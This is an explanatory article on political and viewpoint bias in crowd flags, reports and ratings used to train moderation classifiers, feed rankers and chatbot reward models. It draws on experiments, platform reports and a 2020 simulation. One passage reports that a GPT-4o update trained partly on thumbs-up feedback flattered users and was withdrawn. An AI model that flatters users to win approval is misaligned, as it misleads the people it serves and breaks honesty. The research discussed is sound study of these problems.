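# Partisan and Viewpoint Bias in Crowd Flags Used to Train AI

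## What crowd flags are and how they reach AI training

Social media platforms, dating apps and chatbots all ask their users to judge content. A user can report a post, vote a comment up or down, rate a correction someone else wrote, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. Companies use these signals to run their services and to train machine-learning models, including the classifiers that remove posts and the language models behind chatbots. If people report their political opponents more readily than their allies, a model that learns from the reports may come to treat the two sides unequally. How far this happens depends partly on how the flags reach the model, which they do in three different ways.

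A *flag*, or report, is a user's signal to a platform that an item breaks a rule, is harmful or is misleading. It is private and can lead the platform to remove the item for everyone, whereas muting or blocking an account changes only the user's own feed. Votes and likes take less effort but are vaguer, since a downvote may mean "false", "rude" or "I disagree". Writing notes takes more work. In X's Community Notes (called Birdwatch until late 2022), users write corrective notes on posts and rate each other's notes, and an algorithm selects the notes that win support from people who usually disagree. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer rates text written by a model, so there is no human author to accuse.

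Even plain flags differ from site to site. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) describes how Reddit puts a report button under each post and asks users to choose one of 14 categories, while X puts the option in a drop-down menu and requires several steps. Facebook keeps a list where users can look up the outcomes of their flags. YouTube thanks the flagger but usually sends no further update, so its users have little chance of learning that a report was mistaken.

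### What people use flags for

Kate Crawford and Tarleton Gillespie's 2016 article *What Is a Flag For?* laid the ground for academic work on flagging. It describes flagging as a "complex interplay between users and platforms, humans and algorithms", which makes a flag much more than a yes-or-no verdict on a post. In *Bystanders and Reporters*, a study of people who report illegal content in Germany, Quint et al. (2026) cite the article to warn that a platform can justify a takedown by pointing to a single report with which most users might disagree, and that users can flag strategically to silence opponents.

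For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had flagged something within the past month, most of them from marginalised groups and in their twenties or thirties. All of them relied on their own sense of right and wrong, and few had consulted the platform's rules. They made up their minds first and then picked the closest category. Many saw flagging as a kind of civic duty to help keep the platform clean, and they expected others to do it too.

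Some interviewees had flagged posts because somebody asked them to. One interviewee's friend told a group chat that a post was bothering them and asked everyone to report it. Nobody admitted to misusing flags, but one interviewee knew people who had lost their accounts after hostile users banded together to report them for spam. Both practices matter for training data because ten flags on a post may reflect one person's judgement, with the other nine people flagging it as a favour. Likes are also an unreliable signal, as another interviewee liked offensive posts in the hope that they would spread and draw more flags.

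The interviewees could only guess why platforms offer flags. They mentioned legal compliance, the volume of posts, and data for improving recommendations and moderation. One suspected that flags were a smokescreen to give users a feeling of control. The study interviewed only 25 people and deliberately favoured those with high exposure to online harm, so it cannot establish how common any of these views or motives is. Politics does come up in a larger study by Shim and Jhaver, in which 2,936 US respondents flagged posts through simulated interfaces. The study lists political objection among the known uses of flags, and some respondents wanted to know whether the reviewers were politically neutral.

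### A reviewer's decision as the label

A *harm classifier* is a model trained on labelled examples to predict whether an item is abusive, hateful or otherwise against the rules. During training, the model scores each example, and an algorithm adjusts the model to bring its scores closer to the labels. The trained model can then score posts that nobody has labelled, and the platform decides what to do at each level of confidence. YouTube's systems act alone when they predict a violation with high confidence, but in most cases they send the item to a human reviewer. The classifier's standard of harm depends on its labels, and at YouTube and Meta, reviewers supply many of them.

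King and Gotimer (2020) write in *How We Review Content* that Facebook at first, more than a decade ago, relied only on people to report what they thought inappropriate, and its teams then removed whatever broke the rules. YouTube says that ordinary users, expert "trusted flaggers" and automated systems flag videos, human reviewers judge them, and the company trains its models on the videos that the reviewers remove. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, a flag alone does not take a video down, and reviewers check flagged videos against all of YouTube's rules, whatever reason the flagger gave.

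The reviewer's check can filter out much of the flagger's opinion, but it can't correct for which items get reviewed. A hateful post that no user flags and no automated system catches never reaches a reviewer, so it never gets a label.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in November 2024 that it trains its technology on every decision its reviewers make. According to the same account, reviewers had once spent the vast majority of their time on content that users had flagged. Much of it was mild or plainly within the rules, and many of the reviewers' decisions "weren't that useful for improving our enforcement technology". Meta had therefore begun to rank items for review by their severity, their spread and the likelihood of a violation.

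Two months later, in January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and rely more on user reports before acting on less severe violations. Automated searches would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) contain the first results. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the US, in part by switching off error-prone systems and requiring more confidence before a removal. It also acted on less content, and it found a smaller share of that content before a user did. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike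 in March.

Social Media Today reported that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment fell 20% over three quarters, and pointed out that removing less will by itself produce fewer wrongful removals. This matters for training because user reports start a larger share of the cases in such categories, where people are also likely to disagree about what counts as a violation. In the European Union, which has stricter law, *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes changes from November 2026 that also make it easier to flag illegal content.

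The reviewer in this chain is now often a model. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI did half of Meta's content review by June 2026. The language models learned partly from human reviewers' earlier decisions in appeal cases, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, so those human judgements still influence the new system. Staff have complained that the AI misses nuance and takes down harmless posts. Meta replied, in a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. These averages don't measure whether the errors fall evenly on the two political sides.

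Outsiders can reconstruct little more than this outline. Platforms do not systematically disclose who reports, how often or under what conditions, which Quint et al. call a key obstacle to research. YouTube and Meta confirm that reviewers' decisions train their models, but their accounts don't give the share of those decisions that began with a user's flag.

### The report itself as the label

A company can also leave out the reviewer and train a model on the reports. The dating app Tinder seems to have done so in 2021 for "Are You Sure?", a feature that warns people before they send a message with offensive language. According to both Match Group's *Tinder Introduces Are You Sure?, an Industry-First Feature That is Stopping Harassment* (2021) and Axios' *Tinder tries to curb offensive messages* (2021), the company built the AI on what members had reported in the past. Inappropriate language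 fell by more than 10% in early tests. A related feature asks recipients whether a message bothers them. Reports rose by 46% among people who had seen that question, which also gave Tinder more reports to train on.

Neither account makes clear whether Tinder's staff checked the reports first. The technique is also somewhat uncertain. IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout*, which covers the feature's move to a large language model in 2026, describes the earlier version as keyword detection, so the reports may have served mainly to choose the keywords.

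X offers a clearer case, though the model in question ranks posts and does not judge whether they break a rule. For every viewer and every candidate post, the model behind the "For You" feed predicts the probability of some fifteen actions, from liking and replying to muting, blocking and reporting. In the documentation that X published with its code, the ranking score is a weighted sum:

Final score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

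Reports, mutes and blocks carry negative weights. Social Media Today, citing a Business Insider reporter's reading of the source code, gives –234 for a report and 0.5 for a like. With these weights, a 0.1% chance that the viewer will report a post subtracts 0.234 points, about as much as a 47% chance of a like adds, whether or not the post breaks a rule. The penalty applies only to that viewer's feed, so a partisan who reports opponents mostly changes their own feed. A classifier trained on the same reports and applied to everyone would spread that person's preferences much further.

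### A rating as the reward

Chatbots learn from ratings in a different way, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Since people cannot rate the millions of answers that a model produces during training, developers first use human ratings to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much people will like an answer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

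The ratings usually take the form of comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In the most common formulation, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^–(r(A) – r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices, so whatever swayed those choices, such as accuracy, flattery or political agreement, can end up in the scores. As Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, the chosen answer doesn't have to be correct; it only has to look better than the alternative.

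*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a statement OpenAI issued in April 2025, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ordinary users among the signals its models learn from. OpenAI later explained that an update of 25 April had added a reward signal based on this feedback. The updated model flattered users, and the company withdrew it. The update combined several changes, so the feedback may not have been the only cause, but OpenAI judged that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

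Meta's researchers have tried something similar with the "love" reactions that people leave on answers from its assistant, Meta AI. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million conversations, 100,000 of which had drawn a love reaction. People tended to love answers they thought were correct, but the model gave high scores to warm, emotional language and to farewells, and it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The researchers concluded that the model would probably help only with tone and style. A related method, reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), uses ratings of Community Notes to train a model that writes such notes.

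User clicks are probably not the main source of preference data. Lambert reports that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular language models, and that some applications use their users' choices only to compare models. The balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Very little information is available about the politics of the people whose ratings shaped the leading chatbots.

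### Viewpoint bias, precision and coverage

*Viewpoint bias* is a difference in how often users flag equally harmful or false items, depending on the political view the items express or attack. It is difficult to measure because it requires comparing items that are equally harmful or false. Suppose that in one month users flag 600 posts by supporters of party A and 300 by supporters of party B. B's supporters may do most of the flagging, or the feed may show A's posts to more people who dislike them. The same people may also report a nasty post from A but ignore an equally nasty one from B. Or A's supporters may have written twice as many posts that break the rules, in which case unbiased flaggers would produce the same counts.

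These causes interact, because who does the flagging matters only if people see different posts or judge them differently. They also call for different remedies. Recruiting a more mixed crowd of flaggers could offset the judgements of one side, but if the gap came from real differences in conduct, forcing the counts to be equal would create a bias. Personalised feeds can also change who flags a post. X ranks a post lower for viewers with a high predicted chance of reporting it, so they are less likely to see it, and later reports come from a crowd that the ranking model has helped to select.

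Two measures help separate the questions. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful or false, and *coverage* is the share of all harmful or false items that users flag. The following invented example has 1,000 posts, half from each party, and the same number of harmful posts from each.

| | Party A | Party B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Harmful posts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
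| Flagged posts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Flagged posts that are harmful | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Coverage | 64% | 16% | 40% |

Flaggers are four times as likely to flag a harmful post from party A as one from party B. An auditor who checked only the flagged posts would miss this and might well call the flaggers fair, because four out of five flags are correct for either party. To find the disparity, the auditor has to sample the 950 posts that nobody flagged, which is slow because only 60 of them are harmful.

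Readers often can't answer either question from published figures. Meta's estimate that one or two in ten removals were mistakes does amount to a precision of 80 to 90% for removals. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives wrongful removals as a share of all content, less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals. Whether that means good or poor precision depends on how much Meta removed in total, and the figure doesn't measure how much harmful content stayed up.

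## Who flags, and whether they protect their own side

### The people who report

Just over half of politically active Germans have reported content to a social media platform, compared with 34% of Germans in general, according to survey figures cited by Quint et al. Platforms don't disclose what kind of people report content, so Quint et al. worked with REspect! to find out. REspect! is a German organisation that collects reports of online hate from the public and passes potentially criminal posts to law enforcement. It is also a "trusted flagger" under EU law, so platforms must give its reports priority.

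People who filed a report with REspect! between May 2024 and July 2025 received a link to the survey, so the researchers knew that their respondents had really reported something. They compared 699 of these reporters with 1,353 members of an online panel, whom a polling firm had selected by quota to approximate the German population.

The two groups were almost the same age on average (47 and 46), but on a political scale from 0 (left or liberal) to 100 (right or conservative), the reporters clustered at the left end and the panel around the middle. The reporters were also unusually active politically. Within a year, 84% had signed a petition and half had gone to a protest. When asked to weigh free speech against protection from harm, they gave more weight to protection than the public did.

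Only 18% of the reporters had reported a personal attack, whereas 39% had reported an attack on a group they did not belong to. The most common motive was civic duty (35%), followed by advocacy for a cause (19%). Someone who reports attacks on migrants out of political conviction still supplies politically slanted flags, even if they are not protecting themselves.

Most respondents had used REspect! only once, and a small group of frequent reporters sent a disproportionate share of the reports. Community Notes ratings are similarly concentrated. The frequent reporters' political views were more alike than other reporters', so the flags probably reflect a narrower range of views than the number of flaggers would suggest.

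The size of the left lean is uncertain. REspect! campaigns against online hate, which may put off conservatives, and many respondents went there because they felt that Facebook or X had ignored illegal posts. Only about 5% of Germans report through such organisations. Between 5% and 11% of the people invited each month took part, without pay, and they were probably the most motivated. The two surveys also used different scales, with the reporters placing themselves between "liberal" and "conservative" and the panel between "left" and "right". In German politics "liberal" often refers to the pro-market centre, so the answers aren't exactly comparable. This mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the result describes the users of one portal and may not hold for people who use Instagram's report button.

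More direct evidence about reporting comes from the United States. Feezell, Conroy and colleagues (2023), in *Who Gets Flagged?*, showed 2,500 members of a survey panel four short imitation Twitter feeds, each with one inflammatory post and two harmless ones, and asked which posts they would report. One inflammatory post called a member of Congress a liar and a rapist. Another demanded torture for terrorists, a third called all police officers racist and wanted to "burn it all down", and the last wished members of Antifa, a far-left movement, dead. The researchers had written the posts to provoke without breaking the platforms' rules, so every report was a mistake under those rules. They randomly varied the author's name and photograph to suggest a black or white man or woman, or left the author unidentified.

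The race and gender of a post's author had no detectable effect on reporting, even when they matched the respondent's. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to report each of the four posts, including the attack on the police, which Republicans presumably had more reason to object to than the attack on Antifa. Democrats therefore seemed more willing to report posts, whoever the target was. The researchers had not predicted this difference and found it only in a later analysis, and four posts are weak evidence for a general claim about the parties.

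### Wanting more removed, or favouring one's party

A general readiness to report false posts is easy to confuse with favouritism. Suppose Democrats report many false posts that help Republicans, and Republicans report few that help Democrats. Democrats may want more falsehoods removed in general, or they may be more lenient toward falsehoods that help their own party. People on each side may also believe their own side's false stories and so see nothing to report.

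In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) describe an experiment designed to separate these explanations, which they call the preference gap, party promotion and the fact gap. In the summer of 2021 they showed 1,120 US Democrats and Republicans two false political headlines each and told them that fact-checkers had established that both were false. One headline favoured the respondent's own party (*concordant*) and the other favoured the opposing party (*discordant*). People who favour their party should be more lenient towards the concordant headline, while people who only want more or less content removed should treat the two alike.

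| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

These averages over both kinds of headline show a large preference gap. Favouritism was smaller. Republicans treated concordant and discordant headlines alike, but Democrats wanted to remove 75% of discordant headlines and 64% of concordant ones. Democrats were also 13 percentage points less likely to report a concordant headline as harmful.

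Respondents still rated a fifth of the headlines as accurate after being told they were false, and did so more often when the headline suited their side. Democrats believed 25% of concordant and 11% of discordant headlines, compared with 32% and 21% for Republicans. Some of the Democrats' leniency could therefore be honest error. Among people who accepted that a headline was false, the preference gap stayed the same and the Democrats' favouritism shrank but did not disappear. In a further analysis, belief was estimated to account for about 62% of the Democrats' leniency over removal and 32% of their leniency over reporting. The estimate assumes that no unmeasured trait affects both what people believe and what they want removed, which is hard to verify.

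When one party's supporters are more willing to report posts, they have more influence over the flags, so any favouritism they show has a larger effect. That willingness does not by itself push the flags towards one side. If Democrats mostly see posts by other Democrats, their greater willingness to report could even lead to more flags against their own side.

The gap may also change over time. Appel and colleagues cite research from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats defended free speech more strongly, and they suggest that people may have adopted their current views from party leaders. All the headlines in their study attacked politicians of the opposing party, and respondents only said what they would do, so the result may not apply to other content or to real reports.

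### Organised mass reporting

Survey respondents answer alone and have little reason to lie. On real platforms, groups sometimes agree to report a person for things they haven't done. Meta calls this *mass reporting* and has had a policy against it since early 2021. According to Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022), the policy covers networks that coordinate to get accounts or content wrongly taken down, typically to silence someone.

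The networks that Meta has exposed often targeted critics of a government. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other public critics of the government. Its members mainly used real and duplicate accounts, and filed hundreds or sometimes thousands of complaints against their targets. Meta also removed an operation in Bolivia, linked to the government and the ruling party, that combined mass reporting with fake accounts. According to *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Gleicher, 2023), it praised the government and tried to silence the opposition on several platforms.

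Meta also removed a Russian network of about 200 accounts that had repeatedly reported people in Ukraine and Russia for invented violations (Meta, 2022). Euronews (2022) reported that the accounts coordinated mainly in a cooking-themed Facebook group of about 50 members.

A much larger network in Indonesia, with about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages, mostly targeted people in the country's Wahhabi Muslim community. Its members accused them of hate speech, terrorism and bullying, and replaced letters with numbers in the targets' names to avoid detection. They sometimes created a fake account in a real person's name and used it to report that person for impersonation.

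Some mass reporting isn't political. Zhang and colleagues mention a case on the Chinese platform Weibo, where celebrity fans publicly organised to report critical posts. Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, studied mass reporting as harassment of people who make a living from their online audience and can't simply withdraw from view.

False reports can get accounts suspended, at least temporarily. In Serbia, Instagram suspended the accounts of two photojournalists after dozens of fake profiles had reported them, according to MFRR's *Serbia*, an alert from a European press freedom monitor. In the same series of attacks, other Serbian accounts were suspended because the attackers instead flooded them with fake followers, which triggered Meta's automatic systems. SHARE Foundation's *Instagram sabotage the saga continues* counts some twenty suspensions in one wave and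 notes that Instagram soon restored the accounts. In Ethiopia, the country's most-followed TikTok creator blamed coordinated reports for mass removals of his videos in March 2026. According to Sugebo (2026), *When AI moderation becomes a weapon*, many Ethiopian creators share this suspicion, but it remains an allegation.

No one knows how much reporting is organised in this way. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015), a study of Yahoo Answers, compared the number of flags each user sent and received with the number the site upheld. The two were closely correlated, and the researchers concluded that users were generally not exploiting the system, even though false reports carried no penalty. But Yahoo Answers had much less political conflict than today's large platforms, and even a low overall rate of abuse could include a thousand false complaints against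 one activist.

Meta's published cases can't settle the question because they include only networks the company caught, and they give a network's size more often than the number of its reports that succeeded. They also don't measure how ordinary supporters of two rival parties treat each other's posts. The five threat areas in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) do not include mass reporting, although the company still lists it as a category of threat on its transparency site.

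### Five experiments on attacks against one's own side

*Ingroup bias* in flagging means reporting attacks on one's own side more readily than equal attacks on the other side. Raw flag counts from a platform can't establish this bias. For *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, Enock, Margetts and Bright (2026) therefore used the same insults for both sides and changed only the name of the target.

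The researchers recruited 340 Americans for each of five experiments through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About half of each sample came from each side of a dispute: Democrats and Republicans, supporters and opponents of vaccination, people who do and don't believe in human-made climate change, and, in two experiments, supporters and opponents of abortion rights. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had between 310 and 320 participants in each experiment.

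Participants read a short news story and then scrolled through the comments below it. There were 24 abusive comments, 24 mildly critical ones and a few neutral ones, in random order. The researchers adapted the abuse from real posts, and it included calls to hang one side's supporters and descriptions of them as vermin. A typical criticism was that a party focused on the wrong issues. For the abortion experiments, the researchers changed some of the wording to resemble misogynistic hate and aimed the comments at women on either side. Every comment had a flag icon under it, which participants were told to click if they found the comment offensive and would normally want to report it.

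In the first four experiments, each participant saw attacks on only one side. The fifth repeated the abortion experiment with attacks on both sides in the same feed. To keep the attacks on each side equal, the researchers split the comments into two sets and swapped the targets for half of the participants.

| Dispute | Participants | Abuse flagged: own side / other side | Criticism flagged: own side / other side | Odds ratio for abuse | Difference in plain proportions |
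|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 316 | 50.5% / 43.8% | 2.0% / 0.5% | 1.31 | 15% |
| Vaccination | 316 | 55.3% / 49.4% | 2.8% / 0.4% | 1.27 | 12% |
| Climate change | 320 | 56.5% / 48.6% | 4.6% / 0.5% | 1.37 | 16% |
| Abortion, one target per feed | 319 | 65.4% / 53.7% | 5.0% / 1.0% | 1.63 | 22% |
| Abortion, both targets in one feed | 310 | 60.4% / 56.6% | 4.5% / 2.5% | 1.17 | 7% |

The bias appeared in all five experiments, but whether the language was abusive had a much larger effect. In the party experiment, participants flagged 47.1% of abuse and 1.3% of criticism. Their flagging rates for the two sides differed by 6.7 percentage points, and they still reported most kinds of abuse against the other side at a fairly high rate.

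The paper's abstract makes the bias sound larger. It describes participants as "between 17% and 63% more likely" to flag abuse of their own side, but these figures are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the first abortion experiment, the calculation is:

Own side: 65.4 / 34.6 = 1.89

Other side: 53.7 / 46.3 = 1.16

Odds ratio: 1.89 / 1.16 = 1.63

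The *odds* of a flag were therefore 63% higher for abuse aimed at one's own side. The probability rose from 53.7% to 65.4%, an increase of 22%, but most readers will take "63% more likely" to refer to the probability. In the experiment with the mixed feed, the probability rose from 56.6% to 60.4%, or about 7%. Odds ratios are legitimate, but they exaggerate a difference in probabilities when the event is as common as flagging was here.

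#### Which side showed the bias

In the party experiment, only Republicans protected their own side. They flagged 54.9% of the abuse against Republicans and 41.8% of the abuse against Democrats, while Democrats flagged 45.6% and 46.1%, respectively. Republicans also flagged 3.7% of the mild criticism of their own party but only 0.3% of the mild criticism of Democrats.

Appel and colleagues found the reverse in their experiment, where only Democrats favoured their own party. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the material (false headlines or abuse) and the year, so their results don't contradict each other. Together, though, they make it hard to argue that either party is impartial.

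There is also another way to account for the one-sided result. Suppose that both parties have the same ingroup bias, and that something else made attacks on Republicans look worse to everyone. For Republicans the two effects would add up, and for Democrats they would work against each other:

Republicans: ingroup bias + general effect = 13.1 points

Democrats: ingroup bias – general effect = 0.5 points

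An ingroup bias of 6.8 points on both sides, combined with a general effect of 6.3 points, would fit these numbers exactly. The experiment can't distinguish this from a bias among Republicans alone. Enock and colleagues concede that the news stories may have been subtly more favorable to some groups, or that events at the time may have affected one side more. The same reasoning applies to the headline experiment, which used different false stories for each party, although the researchers had tested them beforehand to keep them similar in intensity.

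Whichever explanation is right, a crowd with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would not have treated the two parties equally here. Opposite biases cancel out in a balanced crowd only if they are equally strong. The average flagging rate would have been about 50% for abuse of Republicans and 44% for abuse of Democrats.

On the other issues, both sides showed some bias. Supporters and opponents of climate science each flagged more abuse and criticism when it was aimed at their own side. In the first abortion experiment, both sides flagged more abuse aimed at their own side, and opponents of abortion rights were also clearly more sensitive to criticism of theirs. The vaccination results depend on the statistical method. A standard comparison of averages showed no difference between the camps, but in a model better suited to yes-or-no decisions, opponents of vaccination were biased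 mainly in flagging abuse, and supporters only in flagging criticism. The researchers saw no consistent left-right pattern across the experiments and had not measured participants' general political orientation.

#### Mild criticism and mixed feeds

Flags on mild criticism deserve more attention than their low rates suggest. Half of the hostile comments in the experiments were abusive, but in most real discussions criticism is probably far more common than abuse. Take an invented feed with 1,000 hostile comments about each party, of which 50 are abusive and 950 mildly critical. At the average rates from the party experiment, a participant would flag the following:

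| | About own party | About other party |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments flagged | 25 | 22 |
| Critical comments flagged | 19 | 5 |
| All flags | 44 | 27 |
| Precision | 57% | 82% |

In this example, commenters treat the two parties identically, yet the participant sends over 60% more flags in defence of their own party. Most of the difference comes from criticism that nobody should have flagged. The size of the effect depends on an invented mix of comments and on very small percentages, so the example is only an illustration. But a platform that studied only abuse would miss the effect.

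Showing participants attacks on both sides of the abortion debate in one feed reduced the bias. When they saw attacks on only one side, they flagged abuse of their own side 11.7 percentage points more often than abuse of the other side. The difference fell to 3.8 points in the mixed feed, because participants flagged less of the abuse against their own side and more of the abuse against the other. Some bias remained in the mixed feed, where supporters of abortion rights flagged 63.1% of the abuse against their own side and 56.8% of the abuse against opponents, while opponents of abortion rights flagged 6.9% of the criticism of their own side and 3.4% of the criticism of supporters.

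Enock and colleagues suggest that the mixed feed reminded people that both sides suffer abuse, and that professional moderators may be less biased for the same reason, since they see attacks on everyone. If so, mixed feeds could help reduce bias. But the two abortion experiments used different participants, and the mixed feed may have made it more obvious that the study was about fairness. People who notice this may try to behave fairly for the researchers but not at home.

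The experimental feeds had no usernames, likes or photographs, and the instructions reminded people to flag. Participants reported about half or more of the abuse they saw. Enock and colleagues cite figures from the British regulator Ofcom suggesting that only 20% of UK internet users had reported the last harmful item they came across in 2023. On a platform, people choose whether to flag. If those who do are the most committed partisans, the real bias could be larger than in the experiments, where everyone was a flagger. The researchers recorded only which side people were on, not how strongly they identified with it.

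### Agreement about the worst hate speech

People may protect their own political camp and still agree with their opponents about other kinds of hate. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, using a survey from December 2023, during the Israel-Hamas war. They gave 3,357 Americans descriptions of social media posts against black, white, Jewish or Palestinian people, and asked whether they would remove the posts and deactivate the account if they ran the platform. They randomly and independently varied the severity of the posts, from criticism and incivility to dehumanising language and incitement, and the party and social position of the person posting, so that they could estimate the effect of each separately.

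Democrats and Republicans had largely the same priorities. Both were more willing to remove hate against black and Jewish people than hate against white people, and both became stricter as the language got worse. Republicans did not give priority to protecting white people, although the researchers had expected them to. The main exception was hate against Palestinians, which Democrats, but not Republicans, were more willing to remove than hate against white people.

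The author's party had no effect on the decision to remove a post. Neither Democrats nor Republicans punished authors from the other party more than those from their own, although the researchers had predicted they would.

Democrats did want more removed than Republicans. They were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to act against most kinds of post, and the difference reached 24.9 points for removing dehumanising posts. They were stricter even about posts against white people and posts by Democrats. This matches the preference gap over false headlines and the higher reporting rates for inflammatory posts, so three experiments now support the conclusion that Democrats are generally more willing to see content removed. The two earlier experiments are not fully independent, because both drew respondents from the same Ipsos panel in the summer of 2021.

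The absence of favouritism is harder to reconcile with the experiments on abuse, likely because the two studies varied different things. Solomon and colleagues changed who had written a post and which ethnic group it attacked, while Enock and colleagues changed which political camp it attacked and did not identify an author. A Republican may judge a racist post by the same standard whether a Democrat or a Republican wrote it, and still be quicker to report an insult against Republicans than one against Democrats. The tasks also differed. Deciding on a policy for posts one has only read about is less likely to provoke anger than seeing a post that calls one's own side vermin.

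Respondents underestimated how much the two parties agreed. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove posts against white people and underestimated how often they would remove posts against black people. Republicans greatly underestimated how often Democrats would remove antisemitic posts. People with these beliefs may suspect the other side of flagging in bad faith even when both sides would have flagged the same post.

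## Whether partisan flaggers still find what is false

People who overlook false posts from their own side can still be right about the posts they flag from the other side. If a Republican flags ten false posts by Democrats and ignores ten false posts by Republicans, the flags show a strong viewpoint bias, but none of them is wrong. Partisanship would do more damage if it also led people to flag accurate reports that they dislike. A 2020 simulation suggests that it does, and that most flags are on neutral, truthful news. But in data from a survey and from Birdwatch, the early version of Community Notes, most flags were correct, including those from committed partisans.

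### A model in which accurate news draws the flags

In *Distortions of political bias in crowdsourced misinformation flagging*, Coscia and Rossi (2020) simulate a social network of about 16,000 users and the news sources they read. Each source has a *polarity*, or political leaning, between –1 and 1 and a *truthfulness* between 0 and 1. Users have only a polarity. Most users and sources have a polarity near 0, the political centre, and extremes are rare. A few sources have thousands of followers, while most have only one.

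Users follow sources with a similar polarity and mostly have like-minded friends. Each source publishes one news item, which its followers see. If a follower shares the item, that person's friends see it too. Everyone who sees it judges how unacceptable it is:

Unacceptability = |pᵢ – pᵤ| / (tᵢ + |pᵢ – pᵤ|)

Here pᵢ is the source's polarity, pᵤ is the user's, and tᵢ is the source's truthfulness, so |pᵢ – pᵤ| is the political distance between source and user. The score ranges from 0 to 1, rising with political distance and falling with truthfulness. Users flag an item if its score is above one threshold, share it if the score is below another, much lower threshold, and otherwise scroll past it.

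Take a user at 0.8 and a source at 0.5 with a truthfulness of 0.55. The distance is 0.3, so the score is:

0.3 / (0.55 + 0.3) = 0.35

With a flagging threshold of 0.3 this user would flag the item, and with a threshold of 0.4 they would not. The same formula gives the user's view of other sources:

| Source | Polarity | Truthfulness | Unacceptability to a user at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally extreme ally | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
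| Moderate ally | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Neutral and accurate | 0 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Extreme opponent | –0.8 | 0.2 | 0.89 |

The user would flag a perfectly accurate neutral report before a mostly false one from an ally. They object most to the extreme opponent's items but will probably never see them. At the sharing threshold Coscia and Rossi mostly use, 0.08, users share a fully accurate item if its source is within 0.087 of them on the political scale, but share an item with a truthfulness of 0.2 only if its source is within 0.017. There are also few users near the extremes. The extreme item therefore stays among followers who agree with it, while the neutral one starts among the many users in the centre and passes from friend to friend until it reaches people at the edges, who flag it.

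The simulations support this for flagging thresholds of 0.3 or lower, where neutral items received the vast majority of flags on average over 50 runs. The pattern did not hold at 0.4 and above, though the model also fitted Facebook's data poorly at those thresholds. Coscia and Rossi then tested a simpler version without politics, in which users followed random sources and judged items only by their truthfulness. Most flags went to the least truthful items. Like-minded friendships mattered a good deal, since the flags became more accurate when the researchers kept the partisan users but let them make friends regardless of politics.

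In a blog post about the paper, *News on Social Media*, Coscia suggests that platforms could design a flagging system that accounts for partisanship, or could stop policing extreme falsehoods, since these rarely leave their bubble and the people inside it wouldn't believe a correction.

### The Italian newspapers behind the model

The idea for the model came from a list of Italian websites. Coscia and Rossi had access to data on links that at least 20 Facebook accounts had shared between January 2017 and June 2018, and they looked at the most shared Italian ones. Nine of the ten most reported domains were national newspapers or news sites, and the tenth, Lercio, was satirical. Fact-checkers had found the reported news stories to be true. Six of the ten are shown here, with each site's traffic in page views per million on the web:

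| Site | Reports | Traffic | Reports per unit of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| la Repubblica | 270 | 54 | 5.0 |
| Il Fatto Quotidiano | 85 | 21 | 4.0 |
| Corriere della Sera | 83 | 30 | 2.8 |
| Il Messaggero | 34 | 2 | 17.0 |
| Lercio (satire) | 29 | 3 | 9.7 |
| TGcom24 | 28 | 28 | 1.0 |

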